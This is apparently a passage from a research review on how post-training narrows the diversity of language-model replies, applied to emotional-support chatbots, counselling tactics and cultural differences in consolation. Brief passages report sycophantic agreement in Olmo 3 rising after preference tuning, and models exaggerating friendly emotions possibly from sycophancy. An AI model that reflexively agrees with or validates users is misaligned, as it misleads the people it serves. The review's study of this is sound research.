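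Karouzos and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same prompts from 15 tasks, usually 500 per task, and collected 16 replies to each prompt. Their main measure was the average semantic distance between those 16 replies, with any written-out reasoning removed.

Most of the tasks involve summarising, maths, coding or stories, and none involves emotional support. The closest to emotional support are PRISM (conversations on value-laden subjects), WildBench (difficult requests from real users) and Alpaca (open-ended instructions). The table shows the percentage of the base model's semantic diversity that each stage removed or restored.

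| Tasks | Line | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15, average | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| PRISM | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| WildBench | Think | −52 | −2 | +6 | 52 |
| | Instruct | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 |
| Alpaca | Think | −56 | −7 | +9 | 46 |
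| | Instruct | −47 | −15 | −2 | 35 |

On average, nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in fine-tuning, while Instruct lost 38 percent there and another 23 percent in preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the data. Two teacher models produce similar replies, so a model that imitates them loses variety at once, while a broader mixture delays part of the loss.

That contrast is much weaker on the conversational tasks. Fine-tuning reduced variety by an average of 61 percent for Think and 58 percent for Instruct across PRISM, WildBench and Alpaca. The paper's text describes Think as losing more at this stage on all 15 tasks, but its figures show Instruct losing more on WildBench and on IFEval, a test of following formatting rules.

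The PRISM results also support the two-teacher explanation less than the paper suggests. Think's replies lost 78 percent of their semantic diversity by the end of training, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to two teachers being unable to represent the range of views that PRISM's topics need. But Instruct's replies also lost 78 percent, even though its training data came from a wider set of sources.

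Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model, so its results may not be a fair test of its own training data. Its fine-tuning restored a median of 40 percent of the variety lost up to that point, which is some evidence that broader data can make a model more varied again. However, the recovery was mostly in other kinds of task. On PRISM, fine-tuning restored about 13 percent of the loss, and on WildBench the replies became more alike.

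The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average, and 95 percent on PRISM. They were also hardly better than the base model at conversation. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred their PRISM replies to the base model's 52 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the finished Instruct model and 94 percent for Think. On Alpaca, however, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of the diversity, including the one whose replies the judge preferred most often.

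The sampling temperature doesn't explain these losses. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's semantic diversity by only 11 percent. They report this only for the base model, so the finished models might vary somewhat more at a higher temperature.

### More varied words, more similar meanings

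The researchers measured lexical diversity by counting the different words and phrases in each set of 16 replies and dividing by the number expected from random draws. On open-ended tasks, this score rose sharply while semantic distance collapsed.

| Task | Model | Lexical diversity | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Base | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| | Think | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| | Instruct | 0.70 | 0.09 |
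| Story writing | Base | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| | Think | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| | Instruct | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Another measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many really different replies a set contains. For PRISM, it fell from 4.6 to 1.6 out of 16 in both lines. A user who disliked the first reply and asked for another would probably get much the same content in different words.

Guo and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the chains of models they trained in 2023. Phrases became less varied, while meanings stayed about as varied as before. But their texts covered a range of topics, which kept the meaning scores up, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt.

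The rise in lexical diversity may also be partly an artefact of the scoring. The score counts repetition within a reply as well as between replies, and base models are prone to repeating themselves. A model that stopped doing so would score higher even if its vocabulary were no richer. The rise wasn't universal either, as lexical diversity fell on school maths problems and on one of the news-summary tasks.

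The semantic figures are suggestive but indirect evidence about empathic style. Suppose a model writes two replies to the person who lost the promotion to Dana, one with a question and one with advice. Both replies mention Dana, the promotion and the hurt, so their vectors will be close together even though the tactics differ. A large fall in semantic distance makes a fall in tactic diversity more likely, but nobody labelled the tactics in the replies that were measured.

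The researchers also tested whether replies contradicted each other. A program compared sentences from pairs of replies and produced a score that is 0 when each implies the other, 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's replies still disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, although their overall meanings had become similar. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether that reflects a real range of opinions or an inconsistent model. They add that a model could keep a high diversity score while dropping whole viewpoints, or look narrow while keeping the ones that matter.

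### Lost errors and lost good replies

Losing some variety can improve a model's replies. If a model gives the right answer to a sum nine times and seven different wrong answers, training that removes the wrong answers will make its replies more alike and more accurate.

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance among all 16 replies and then among only the correct ones, to separate variety lost through fewer errors from variety lost among correct replies. On HumanEval, a coding test, narrowing among correct replies accounted for less than 10 percent of the loss, so nearly all of it came from fewer errors. That share was 57 to 64 percent for maths and 83 percent on IFEval, where the model mostly lost acceptable ways of following the same instruction.

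Emotional support has no set of correct answers, so this method doesn't apply directly. But the base model certainly produces some useless variety there too. A base model only continues text, so after a message about a lost promotion it might add more complaints in the user's voice or drift into an unrelated forum post. Such replies would differ widely in meaning but help no one. The judge's strong preference for the finished models on PRISM suggests that some of the 78 percent was this kind of variety.

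Good variety can also disappear, as it did in creative writing. The judge preferred stories from both finished models to the base model's 97 percent of the time, but the finished models' stories had 63 percent lower semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues describe these as better stories with formulaic variation. Someone reading a single story benefits, and the loss of variety is noticeable only across many stories.

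A fairer test of supportive replies would have people discard the unhelpful ones from each checkpoint, then compare the tactics in the rest.

### Raters who favour familiar text

The main rival explanation for uniform replies is that preference tuning rewards conventional replies, whoever wrote the examples. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. If raters show this bias when they compare replies, the model learns to be typical as well as helpful.

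Zhang and colleagues express a rater's score for reply y to message x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise.

Here r_true is the reply's true quality, and π_ref is the probability a base model assigns to it, used as a measure of how typical the reply is. The weight α is zero if raters care only about quality and positive if they also favour typical text.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than a reply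 one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

Among equally correct replies, a more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably reward that. The estimate may therefore partly reflect real differences in quality that the correctness rating didn't measure.

When training maximises this score while staying close to the base model, the ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

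As in the earlier calculation for direct preference optimisation, β limits how far the model can move. The last factor is the same for equally good replies, so only the power γ affects their relative shares. Suppose three equally good ways of consoling someone start with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With γ at 2, each share is squared and then rescaled, giving 78, 20 and 2 percent. Among equally good replies, training therefore favours the more familiar ones. Such ties should be common in consolation, where a question, a story and a piece of advice can all be good replies to the same message.

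The estimated α shouldn't go straight into the formula for γ, because the experiment measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of a whole reply. The raters' odds are a safer guide: they favoured a reply that was one standard deviation more typical by about 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, the ideal tuned model would multiply the odds of the more typical reply by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33, though real training stops short of this ideal.

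Using a single score for everyone can narrow replies even if raters don't favor familiar ones. Suppose that when people are upset, 60 percent strongly want advice and 40 percent strongly want questions. Averaging their preferences gives advice a modest lead, just as if everyone slightly preferred it. Preference tuning can then turn that lead into advice for nearly everyone, including people who strongly want questions. Karouzos and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) for the finding that a single reward can amplify majority preferences until they almost completely dominate.

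### What Olmo 3 shows about each cause

A large loss of variety doesn't require preference tuning, because Think had lost 62 percent before that stage began. Models wrote all of Think's fine-tuning replies, which is consistent with the idea that model-written text reduces variety but doesn't prove it. Fine-tuning also turns a program that continues any text into one that answers questions, and that change would remove some variety even if people had written every example.

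Preference tuning can remove much more diversity, as it did from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues argue that it removed less from Think because Think had little left to lose. That can't be the full explanation, because Think lost about a tenth of its remaining diversity at this stage, while Instruct lost over a third. The two models were also trained on different preference data, and any of the pairs that only Instruct received could have narrowed it more. The study didn't vary the data and the method separately, and Karouzos and colleagues are suitably careful about this in places, writing for instance that the location of the loss "co-varies with data composition".

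Human raters' liking for familiar replies can't have directly affected Olmo 3's preference stage, because models supplied the preferences. For Think, the developers simply marked the larger Qwen model's reply as the better one. *Olmo 3* reports that further imitation of the larger model had made Think worse, but that training on the contrast between the larger model's replies and much weaker ones still helped. For Instruct, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs of this kind and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model.

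But judge models may share the raters' bias. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies judged by GPT-4. Five base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 58 to 60 percent of pairs, compared with 52 to 56 percent for a set of summaries judged by people. This comparison doesn't hold quality constant, so better replies may have been more probable. Still, it gives no reason to think that replacing human raters with a model removes the pull towards typical text.

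Preference pairs can also pass on habits unrelated to their subject matter. The study of sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to go along with the user, found that the rate in Olmo 3 more than doubled after preference tuning. Training on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised it more than training on the GPT-judged pairs. A supportive chatbot that agrees more readily could easily validate users more and ask fewer awkward questions.

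So the two explanations overlap. Olmo 3's preference tuning was itself training on model-written text, and its fine-tuning may have carried over the effects of preference tuning on the models that wrote its data. OpenAI had used human ratings to tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before Instruct was trained on their replies. A model trained on such replies can pick up the raters' preferences without being trained on any ratings itself.

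Tests of other checkpoints also give fine-tuning a large role, but they disagree on whether it matters most:

- *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts and checked how closely several open models matched the crowd after each stage. Fine-tuning raised the share of Olmo 3.1 32B's answers that agreed with the most common one from 23 to 54 percent. Later stages changed little.
- *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible continuations the older OLMo 2 had while writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced this by 42 percent and preference tuning by 21 percent. In the 13-billion model, the figures were 15 and 26 percent.
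- *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity in the smaller OLMo 2 model fell at every stage, including reinforcement learning.

In the OLMo 2 story results, changing only the model's size changed which training stage removed the most variety, so findings from one 7-billion-parameter model may not generalize. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that narrowing isn't guaranteed, since outputs can be more varied than the text the model is supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

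### How much of the variety a prompt can bring back

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering was limiting the variety of Think's replies. They turned the reasoning off by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On PRISM, semantic distance rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, far below the base model's 0.41. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that changing how the model generates replies is not enough to fix it.

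The paper's statement that diversity never recovered is wrong for the three summarising tasks, where skipping the reasoning raised semantic distance by 80 to 140 percent. The summaries also got much worse, so part of the added variety was probably error.

Zhang and colleagues had more success when they asked for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. In theory, a model that keeps producing one typical joke may still be able to describe the wider range it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this kind of request raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Some of the variety that post-training seems to have removed is therefore still available with the right prompt.

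The researchers also tried the method on social dialogue. They had models play people being asked to donate to a children's charity, and compared them with real participants. With the new prompt, the simulated people resisted more, sometimes changed their minds, and gave amounts closer to those in the human conversations. Their wording also became more varied, though it remained more complex than people's. A developer could use the same prompt to generate more varied support conversations, but the experiment varied the person being persuaded, so it doesn't show whether the method would widen the range of tactics a supporter uses.

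## Fine-tuning on human text, one model's text or several models' text

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same chatbots on answers to the same general questions, written by people, by one language model or by several models. The Olmo 3 study had no such comparison with human-written replies.

### Three kinds of answers to the same questions

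The human answers came from Databricks-Dolly-15K, a public set of about 15,000 questions and tasks, from factual queries to creative writing. The generated answers came from twelve models in three size groups. Each group had one version of Llama 3.1 and three models from other developers. Llama wrote every answer in the single-source training sets, while all four models in a size group contributed to the multi-source sets. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

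The human answers averaged 78.5 tokens and the models' answers 243.2. For lexical diversity, the paper gives people 89.15 and models 79.60, on a scale where 100 means that no words or short phrases recur. But the appendix labels these as scores within single answers, so length alone could explain much of the gap. (The twelve models' scores in the appendix also average 81.5, not 79.60.)

Comparing equal amounts of text is fairer. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted Heaps' law,

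V(n) = K × n^β,

which estimates how many different words V appear in the first n tokens. With a larger β, new words keep turning up for longer. It was 0.62 for people and between 0.53 and 0.58 for the models. On the fitted curves, people and GPT-4o are almost level after 10,000 tokens, at about 3,700 and 3,500 different words. After a million tokens, people have used about 64,000 and GPT-4o about 46,000. Even this comparison favours people somewhat. Their answers are so short that a million tokens cover nearly three times as many questions, and more questions bring in more subjects.

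### What the tuned models wrote

Each tuned model answered about 1,500 new questions from the same collection. Schaffelder and Gatt relied mainly on perplexity to compare the results. For a reply of n tokens, it is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one half, its perplexity on that text is 2. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column measures how little the wording overlaps between replies.

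| Source of training answers | Original model's perplexity on the tuned model's replies | Tuned model's perplexity on people's answers | Lexical diversity within replies | Lexical diversity across replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 |
| One model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| Several models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 |

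Training on human answers changed the model's replies the most. Training on one model's answers made its replies slightly more predictable, while training on several models' answers made them slightly less predictable. Results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter model, with a perplexity of 2.41 after training on human answers and between 1.15 and 1.42 after training on model-written answers.

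Perplexity is only an indirect sign of range. On average, the logarithm of the figure in the second column is

H(q) + KL(q‖p₀),

where q is the tuned model and p₀ the original. H(q) is the tuned model's own entropy per token, so it does measure variety. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's word choices have moved from the original's. Neither term can be negative, so a low perplexity does show that the replies to a given question vary little in wording. A high one could come from either term. Suppose a model answered every sad message with "Worse things happen at sea, petal." The original model would give that reply a very low probability, so its perplexity would be high, yet the tuned model would have no range at all.

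Human text has no clear advantage on the more direct measures. Across replies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on human answers had the least varied wording of the four, although that score comes from a sample of only 100 replies. The larger model became more varied with human answers, rising from 58.4 to 61.5, but it reached 61.7 with answers from several large models. Differences in semantic diversity were not significant for either model. None of these scores measures how much a model's replies to the same question vary, because they compare replies to different questions.

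### Several sources or unfamiliar ones

The apparent benefit of several sources may be due instead to which model wrote the single-source answers. Llama wrote all of them, so the 8-billion-parameter model in that condition was trained on its own output and had little new to learn. Its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, but 2.20 on Falcon's, 2.52 on Qwen's and 3.15 on Gemma's. Training on Gemma's answers alone might have changed its style more than training on the mixture did.

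Schaffelder and Gatt didn't test training on text from just one model by another developer, the case that matters most for supportive chatbots because projects such as ExTES and CACTUS rely on one outside teacher model. Their results show that text from a mixture of models is a better substitute for human text than text from a Llama model's own family. Training on the mixture improved the smaller model's predictions of people's answers, while training on its own answers made them worse.

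Making generated text more varied also does not necessarily make it more like human text. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) created seven versions of a generated dataset with increasing lexical diversity, for both story completion and questions about long texts. Models trained on the more varied versions predicted human text better, but none did as well as models trained on human data. For the stories, the most varied version was the furthest from the human data in its overall distribution. A developer who adds topics until a diversity score matches the human one may therefore end up with text that varies in different ways from human text.

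### Counting effective choices

A better test compares how often two replies to the same message coincide. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(a)².

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a. The inverse of the collision probability, 1/C(p), is the effective number of choices. Four equally likely answers have a collision probability of 1/4, so they count as four choices. If one answer has a probability of 85 percent and the other three have 5 percent each, the effective number drops to about 1.4. Longer texts almost never match exactly, so the researchers replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

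They prove a limit on how far a model's range can differ from that of its target:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the divergence of the model q from the target p. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions can differ in the probability of any event by at most the square root of half their divergence. A collision involves a pair of answers, and the divergence between pairs is twice that between single answers, so half of it is the divergence between single answers.

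The theorem matters here because supervised fine-tuning minimises this same divergence, KL(p‖q), plus a constant that depends only on the data. With enough examples and a good fit, the model's range must approach the target's, whether the model started out too narrow or too varied.

With few examples, fine-tuning can miss in either direction. Over many training runs, the average gap in collision probability is

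variance + |b|² + 2(p·b),

where b is the average error in the model's probabilities. The first two terms always push towards narrowness. Suppose people choose equally between asking a question and giving advice, so C is 0.5. If one training run learns a 70/30 split and another a 30/70 split, the average is right, but each model has a C of 0.58. The last term can offset this when the model gives too little probability to the common answers. The researchers trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages and found gaps in both directions.

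### Surveys and computer programs

The researchers compared a model's answers with people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They told the model a respondent's demographic group, such as age, sex and education, and asked it to choose an answer. They then divided the model's collision probability (the chance that two answers match) by that of respondents in the same group. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices.

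Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 answers, all four came within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. One small Qwen model started closest to the human level, but fine-tuning on a little data from the US General Social Survey made it narrower than it had been before fine-tuning, raising its ratio to 2.22 before it recovered with more data.

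The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models on human solutions to programming problems. They measured similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models' solutions were more varied than people's, and the two Gemma models' were less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1.

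These results are compatible with the narrowing of Olmo 3, because it was trained to match the range of its fine-tuning replies, and most of those replies came from other models.

Multiple-choice answers are much easier to fit than consoling replies. Divergence adds up over a reply, so an error of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens. The theorem then guarantees nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. It is more informative about a single choice, such as which tactic to use next. The theorem also applies to the probabilities a program actually samples from, so a developer who fits human data perfectly and then lowers the temperature will narrow the replies again.

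### What narrow data would teach a supporter

The researchers fine-tuned the chatbots only on human answers, but the theorem holds for any target. It implies that a model that fits narrow data well must become about as narrow as the data, even if it started with more range. Nobody has measured this for supportive tactics.

The strategy shares that Gong and colleagues reported for counselling datasets roughly indicate the size of the effect. In ESConv, the squares of the eight shares add up to a collision probability of 0.175, or 5.7 effective strategies. The Dual Agent set has a collision probability of 0.377, or 2.7 effective strategies. If a model were trained on each set and both had a divergence of 0.01 from their data, then by the theorem the ESConv model would have at least 3.6 effective strategies and the Dual Agent model at most about 3.6. If both fit their data perfectly, they would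 have 5.7 and 2.7.

The same arithmetic shows when mixing sources should help. Each mixture in the table takes half its turns from each set.

| Training data | Effective strategies |
|---|---|
| ESConv | 5.7 |
| CACTUS | 4.0 |
| Zero-shot | 3.2 |
| Dual Agent | 2.7 |
| PsychEval | 2.3 |
| Dual Agent and PsychEval | 3.2 |
| Dual Agent and Zero-shot | 3.0 |
| Dual Agent and ESConv | 4.5 |

Dual Agent relies on affirmation and PsychEval on questions, so mixing them gives a wider range of tactics than either has alone. Mixing Dual Agent with Zero-shot gives a range between the two, because both rely on affirmation. Adding a second teacher therefore helps if its habits differ from the first's, which is doubtful given that one template fits most replies from three families of chatbots. No mixture of the generated sets can supply a tactic that all of them lack. Replacing half of the Dual Agent data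 with human dialogue would widen the range more than replacing it with PsychEval or Zero-shot does.

All these figures are calculated over every turn in a dataset, whereas the theorem's most useful applications concern replies to one prompt. The difference could be large, because a fixed sequence of three tactics counts as three effective strategies overall but only one at any given moment. The average collision probability at a given moment can't be lower than the collision probability for the whole dataset, so an overall figure of 2.7 effective strategies indicates a narrow set. A figure of 5.7 is less informative, because it could also come from a fixed sequence. To find out, researchers would need several people's replies to the same message, but ESConv has only one reply at each point.

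### Direct tests on supportive dialogue

The decisive experiment would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on human support dialogues and another on matched generated dialogues, then count the tactics in both models' replies. Nobody appears to have published it. *CounselTraj* (2026) reports that counsellors in generated dialogues often repeat a fixed pattern, such as empathy followed by a question, and warns that models trained on these dialogues may learn rigid responses. Several studies have run part of the experiment.

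Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026), in *CounselPlex*, counted tactics before and after fine-tuning PersonaPlex, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. They trained it on a mixture of ESConv and ESCoT, a set of support dialogues whose responses ChatGPT wrote.

| Share of replies (%) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reference replies in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 37.1 | 23.8 | 17.3 |
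| Questions | 16.7 | 32.9 | 21.9 |
| Suggestions | 23.5 | 17.5 | 23.9 |
| Reflecting feelings | 5.2 | 4.5 | 17.0 |
| Self-disclosure | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Effective strategies | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The bottom row applies the collision formula to all eight strategies. Training on partly model-written dialogue gave this model slightly more range, as the theorem predicts for a model that starts out narrower than its data. But it didn't learn the whole mix of strategies. It used questions more often than they appear in the data and hardly ever reflected feelings. The researchers trained no model on ESConv or ESCoT alone, so we can't tell from the results which of the two widened its range.

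The study also shows how generated dialogue could come to make up a larger share of later training sets. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, gave ESCoT's model-written reference replies an average of 3.47 out of 5 and ESConv's human-written ones 2.86. The researchers note that the gap may partly reflect the judge's biases. A developer who used such scores to choose training dialogues would tend to discard the human ones.

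In *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven base models separately on questions and answers written by GPT-3.5, on exchanges from real sessions between health coaches and people caring for dying relatives, and on both. To protect privacy, a Mistral model had condensed each page of the real transcripts into one question and one answer. The human data was therefore in a model's wording, which weakens the comparison. The subjects also differed, since the generated data covered 33 common mental health topics.

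Xu and colleagues scored quality, but their judges disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the models trained on GPT-3.5's text, while Gemini Pro usually preferred those trained on the real sessions. Four human raters agreed with GPT-4 Turbo for six of the seven base models. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 Turbo favours language like its own. Schaffelder and Gatt's results make that plausible, because fine-tuning weakened models' preference for their own text, and training on human text weakened it most. These ratings don't measure the range of empathic styles, but they could lead a developer to choose generated data even when real sessions are available.

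Another group of models would make a useful starting point for counting tactics. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven open models each write 2,090 therapy conversations based on real patients' questionnaires. They fine-tuned the same Llama model separately on each set, and on real counselling sessions rewritten by GPT-4, then assessed the results with exam questions and expert ratings. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) similarly trained one Llama model on each of four generated datasets and scored qualities such as empathy and specificity. Vu and colleagues released their models, so anyone could send them all the same messages and label the tactics in the replies. That would show how much a fine-tuned model adopts the style of the model that wrote its training data, though the sessions GPT-4 rewrote would again be a poor substitute for human wording.

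*Are You Listening to Me?* (Knob, Rigatti and colleagues, 2025) is a very small study in which a communication expert wrote 24 short dialogues, and ChatGPT and Gemini continued them, leaving the human wording intact. The researchers guided the models with prompts and didn't retrain them, although the title mentions fine-tuning. The continuations grew more positive by an automatic measure of sentiment, much as the expert's dialogues had. The expert gave both models top marks for being friendly, nice and sensible, but the lowest possible mark for empathic listening, objecting that the continuations passed judgement and did little to explore the speaker's feelings and needs.

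In one dialogue, someone is fed up with a housemate's dirty dishes. In the expert's version, the listener names the anger and then the need for respect. In Gemini's continuation, the listener soon suggests talking directly to the housemate, then seeing a therapist or setting firmer boundaries. The evidence is weak because it comes from one expert who knew that machines had written the text, and because the 24 original dialogues all illustrated one approach to listening. Still, the study shows that a few good human examples in a prompt may not be enough to stop a chatbot from returning to advice.

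Gueorguieva and colleagues have already collected replies from people and from chatbots to the same posts. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the human replies and another on the chatbot replies, then compare the tactics they use on new posts. But each set has only about 300 replies, which is probably too few, since the survey models needed about 3,000 examples to learn the spread of multiple-choice answers. A larger test would need several human replies to each message and generated replies of similar length. It should also start from a model with no chat training, because an ordinary chatbot would already follow the template.

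## Cultural fit: how support differs between societies and what models do

ESConv, the human reference in most of these experiments, contains only English conversations. Societies differ in what they expect from a kind person, so a chatbot could match ESConv's mix of tactics exactly and still comfort people in ways many would find odd.

### How people comfort each other

In *Culture and Social Support* (2008), the psychologists Heejung Kim, David Sherman and Shelley Taylor reviewed evidence that Asians and Asian Americans are more reluctant than European Americans to ask people close to them for help. The main reason was concern for the relationship, such as not wanting to burden a friend. Asians and Asian Americans benefited more from implicit support, which is the comfort of being with close people, or just thinking about them, without discussing the problem.

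In one experiment the review covers, some participants wrote a letter asking for support before a stressful task, and others wrote about a group they were close to. Asian Americans showed less stress after writing about the group, in both their own ratings and their levels of the hormone cortisol. The letter worked better for European Americans.

The friend who brings food to the person who lost out to Dana is giving something close to implicit support. A chatbot can hardly do that, because it can only respond to a problem that someone has typed out. But people keep quiet about their problems mainly to avoid burdening others, and that reason may not apply to a chatbot, which can't be burdened.

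Cultures also differ in how people give support. *Culture and Social Support Provision* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2012) found that European Americans gave emotional support more often than practical help, a preference that Japanese participants didn't share. *Let Me Tell You What to Do* (Chentsova-Dutton and Vaughn, 2012) found that Russians gave advice more readily than European Americans.

Sympathy can differ in tone even between two Western countries. *Focusing on the Negative* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2014) reports four studies of Americans and Germans. American sympathy cards had more positive and less negative content than German ones. Americans also had a stronger wish to avoid negative feelings, which helped to explain why they were less comfortable dwelling on the loss when they imagined consoling someone whose father had died. In the last study, the researchers randomly assigned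 people in both countries to push negative images away or pull them closer. Those who pushed the images away were then less likely to choose a card with negative content. Because assignment was random, this is better evidence of a cause than the comparison of cards. A line such as "There will be other openings" might therefore comfort an American but seem to a German like changing the subject.

All these results are differences between averages, so they are a poor guide to any one person. Broad labels such as "collectivist" are not much more reliable. Kim and colleagues describe Asian participants who hold back for the sake of the group. The Latin Americans in the next study also value close ties, but they express their emotions more than European Americans do.

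### Six models and 598 people

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such differences by comparing six models with 598 people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. The human data came from a 2024 study by the psychologist Cristina Salvador and colleagues, in which each person imagined four everyday situations and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions.

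Eight of the twelve were social emotions. Engaging emotions tie people together: friendly feelings, closeness to others, guilt and shame. Disengaging emotions set the individual apart: pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration. (One of the paper's tables puts anger under engaging and guilt under disengaging, which contradicts its own text.)

The researchers told each model to answer as someone from one of the three countries, in Spanish for Mexico and Chile, and repeated every question 190 times. The six models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, all well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The table shows how many models reproduced each human result.

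| Human result | Same result | Opposite result | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Among positive emotions, both groups express engaging ones more | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| That gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Among negative emotions, both groups express disengaging ones more | 5 | 1 | 0 |
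| That gap is larger for European Americans | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both groups express positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the results hold for both groups, and the models reproduced them in 17 of 18 cases. When a correct answer required treating European Americans differently from Latin Americans, the models matched in only 4 of 24 cases. The matches in the first row may not reflect any information about Latin America, because a model that always puts engaging emotions first would also get that row right.

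Surprisingly, the models failed on European Americans, who wrote much of their training text. They exaggerated positive engaging emotions most of all, and five of the six did so more for the American persona than for the Latin American ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this may be related to sycophancy and to preference tuning, which rewards friendly signals towards the user. If they are right, the models' answers reflected their training as assistants more than the way Americans respond.

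The bias was weaker when the models had to choose which of two emotions they would express more strongly. Five of the six still favoured engaging emotions for the American persona, but only in 54 to 69 percent of choices, and Gemini switched to the human pattern.

The models' answers were also much less varied than people's. The researchers converted the Shannon entropy of the answers into an effective number of scale points, which is 6 when all six points are chosen equally often. The models averaged 2.79 for the American persona, 3.30 for the Mexican and 3.23 for the Chilean, while people averaged 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in both Mexico and Chile. People from the same country used nearly the whole scale, which is a good argument against treating nations as uniform.

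This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each human group contained about 200 people with their own histories, while each model played the same barely described person 190 times. Adding an age, a job and a temperament to the persona might have made the answers more varied. Raising the sampling temperature made no significant difference to variety for most models. It did make Qwen's answers more varied, but they then matched the human results less well. The models' answers also correlated more strongly with each other (0.72 on average) than with people's answers (0.47).

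Survey respondents reported how strongly they would express their own emotions, which bears only indirectly on how they comfort others. A person can be reserved about their own pride and still be a warm listener. Still, a supporter that expects every user to express friendly feelings more readily than anger might misjudge someone who is furious about Dana.

### The language of the prompt

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also questioned the Mexican and Chilean personas in English instead of Spanish. All six models came closer to the human results overall, though some did worse on a few individual findings. They improved mainly in reproducing Latin Americans' larger gap between engaging and disengaging positive emotions and their greater overall expressiveness. The change couldn't correct the error about European Americans, because that persona had already been answering in English.

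The researchers infer that the models' knowledge of Latin American culture is easier to reach in English than in Spanish. Another possible explanation is that English text contains many outsiders' descriptions of Latin Americans as emotional, so an English prompt brings out a stereotype that happens to agree with the survey. Either way, users can't easily benefit, because someone who writes to a chatbot in Spanish wants an answer in Spanish.

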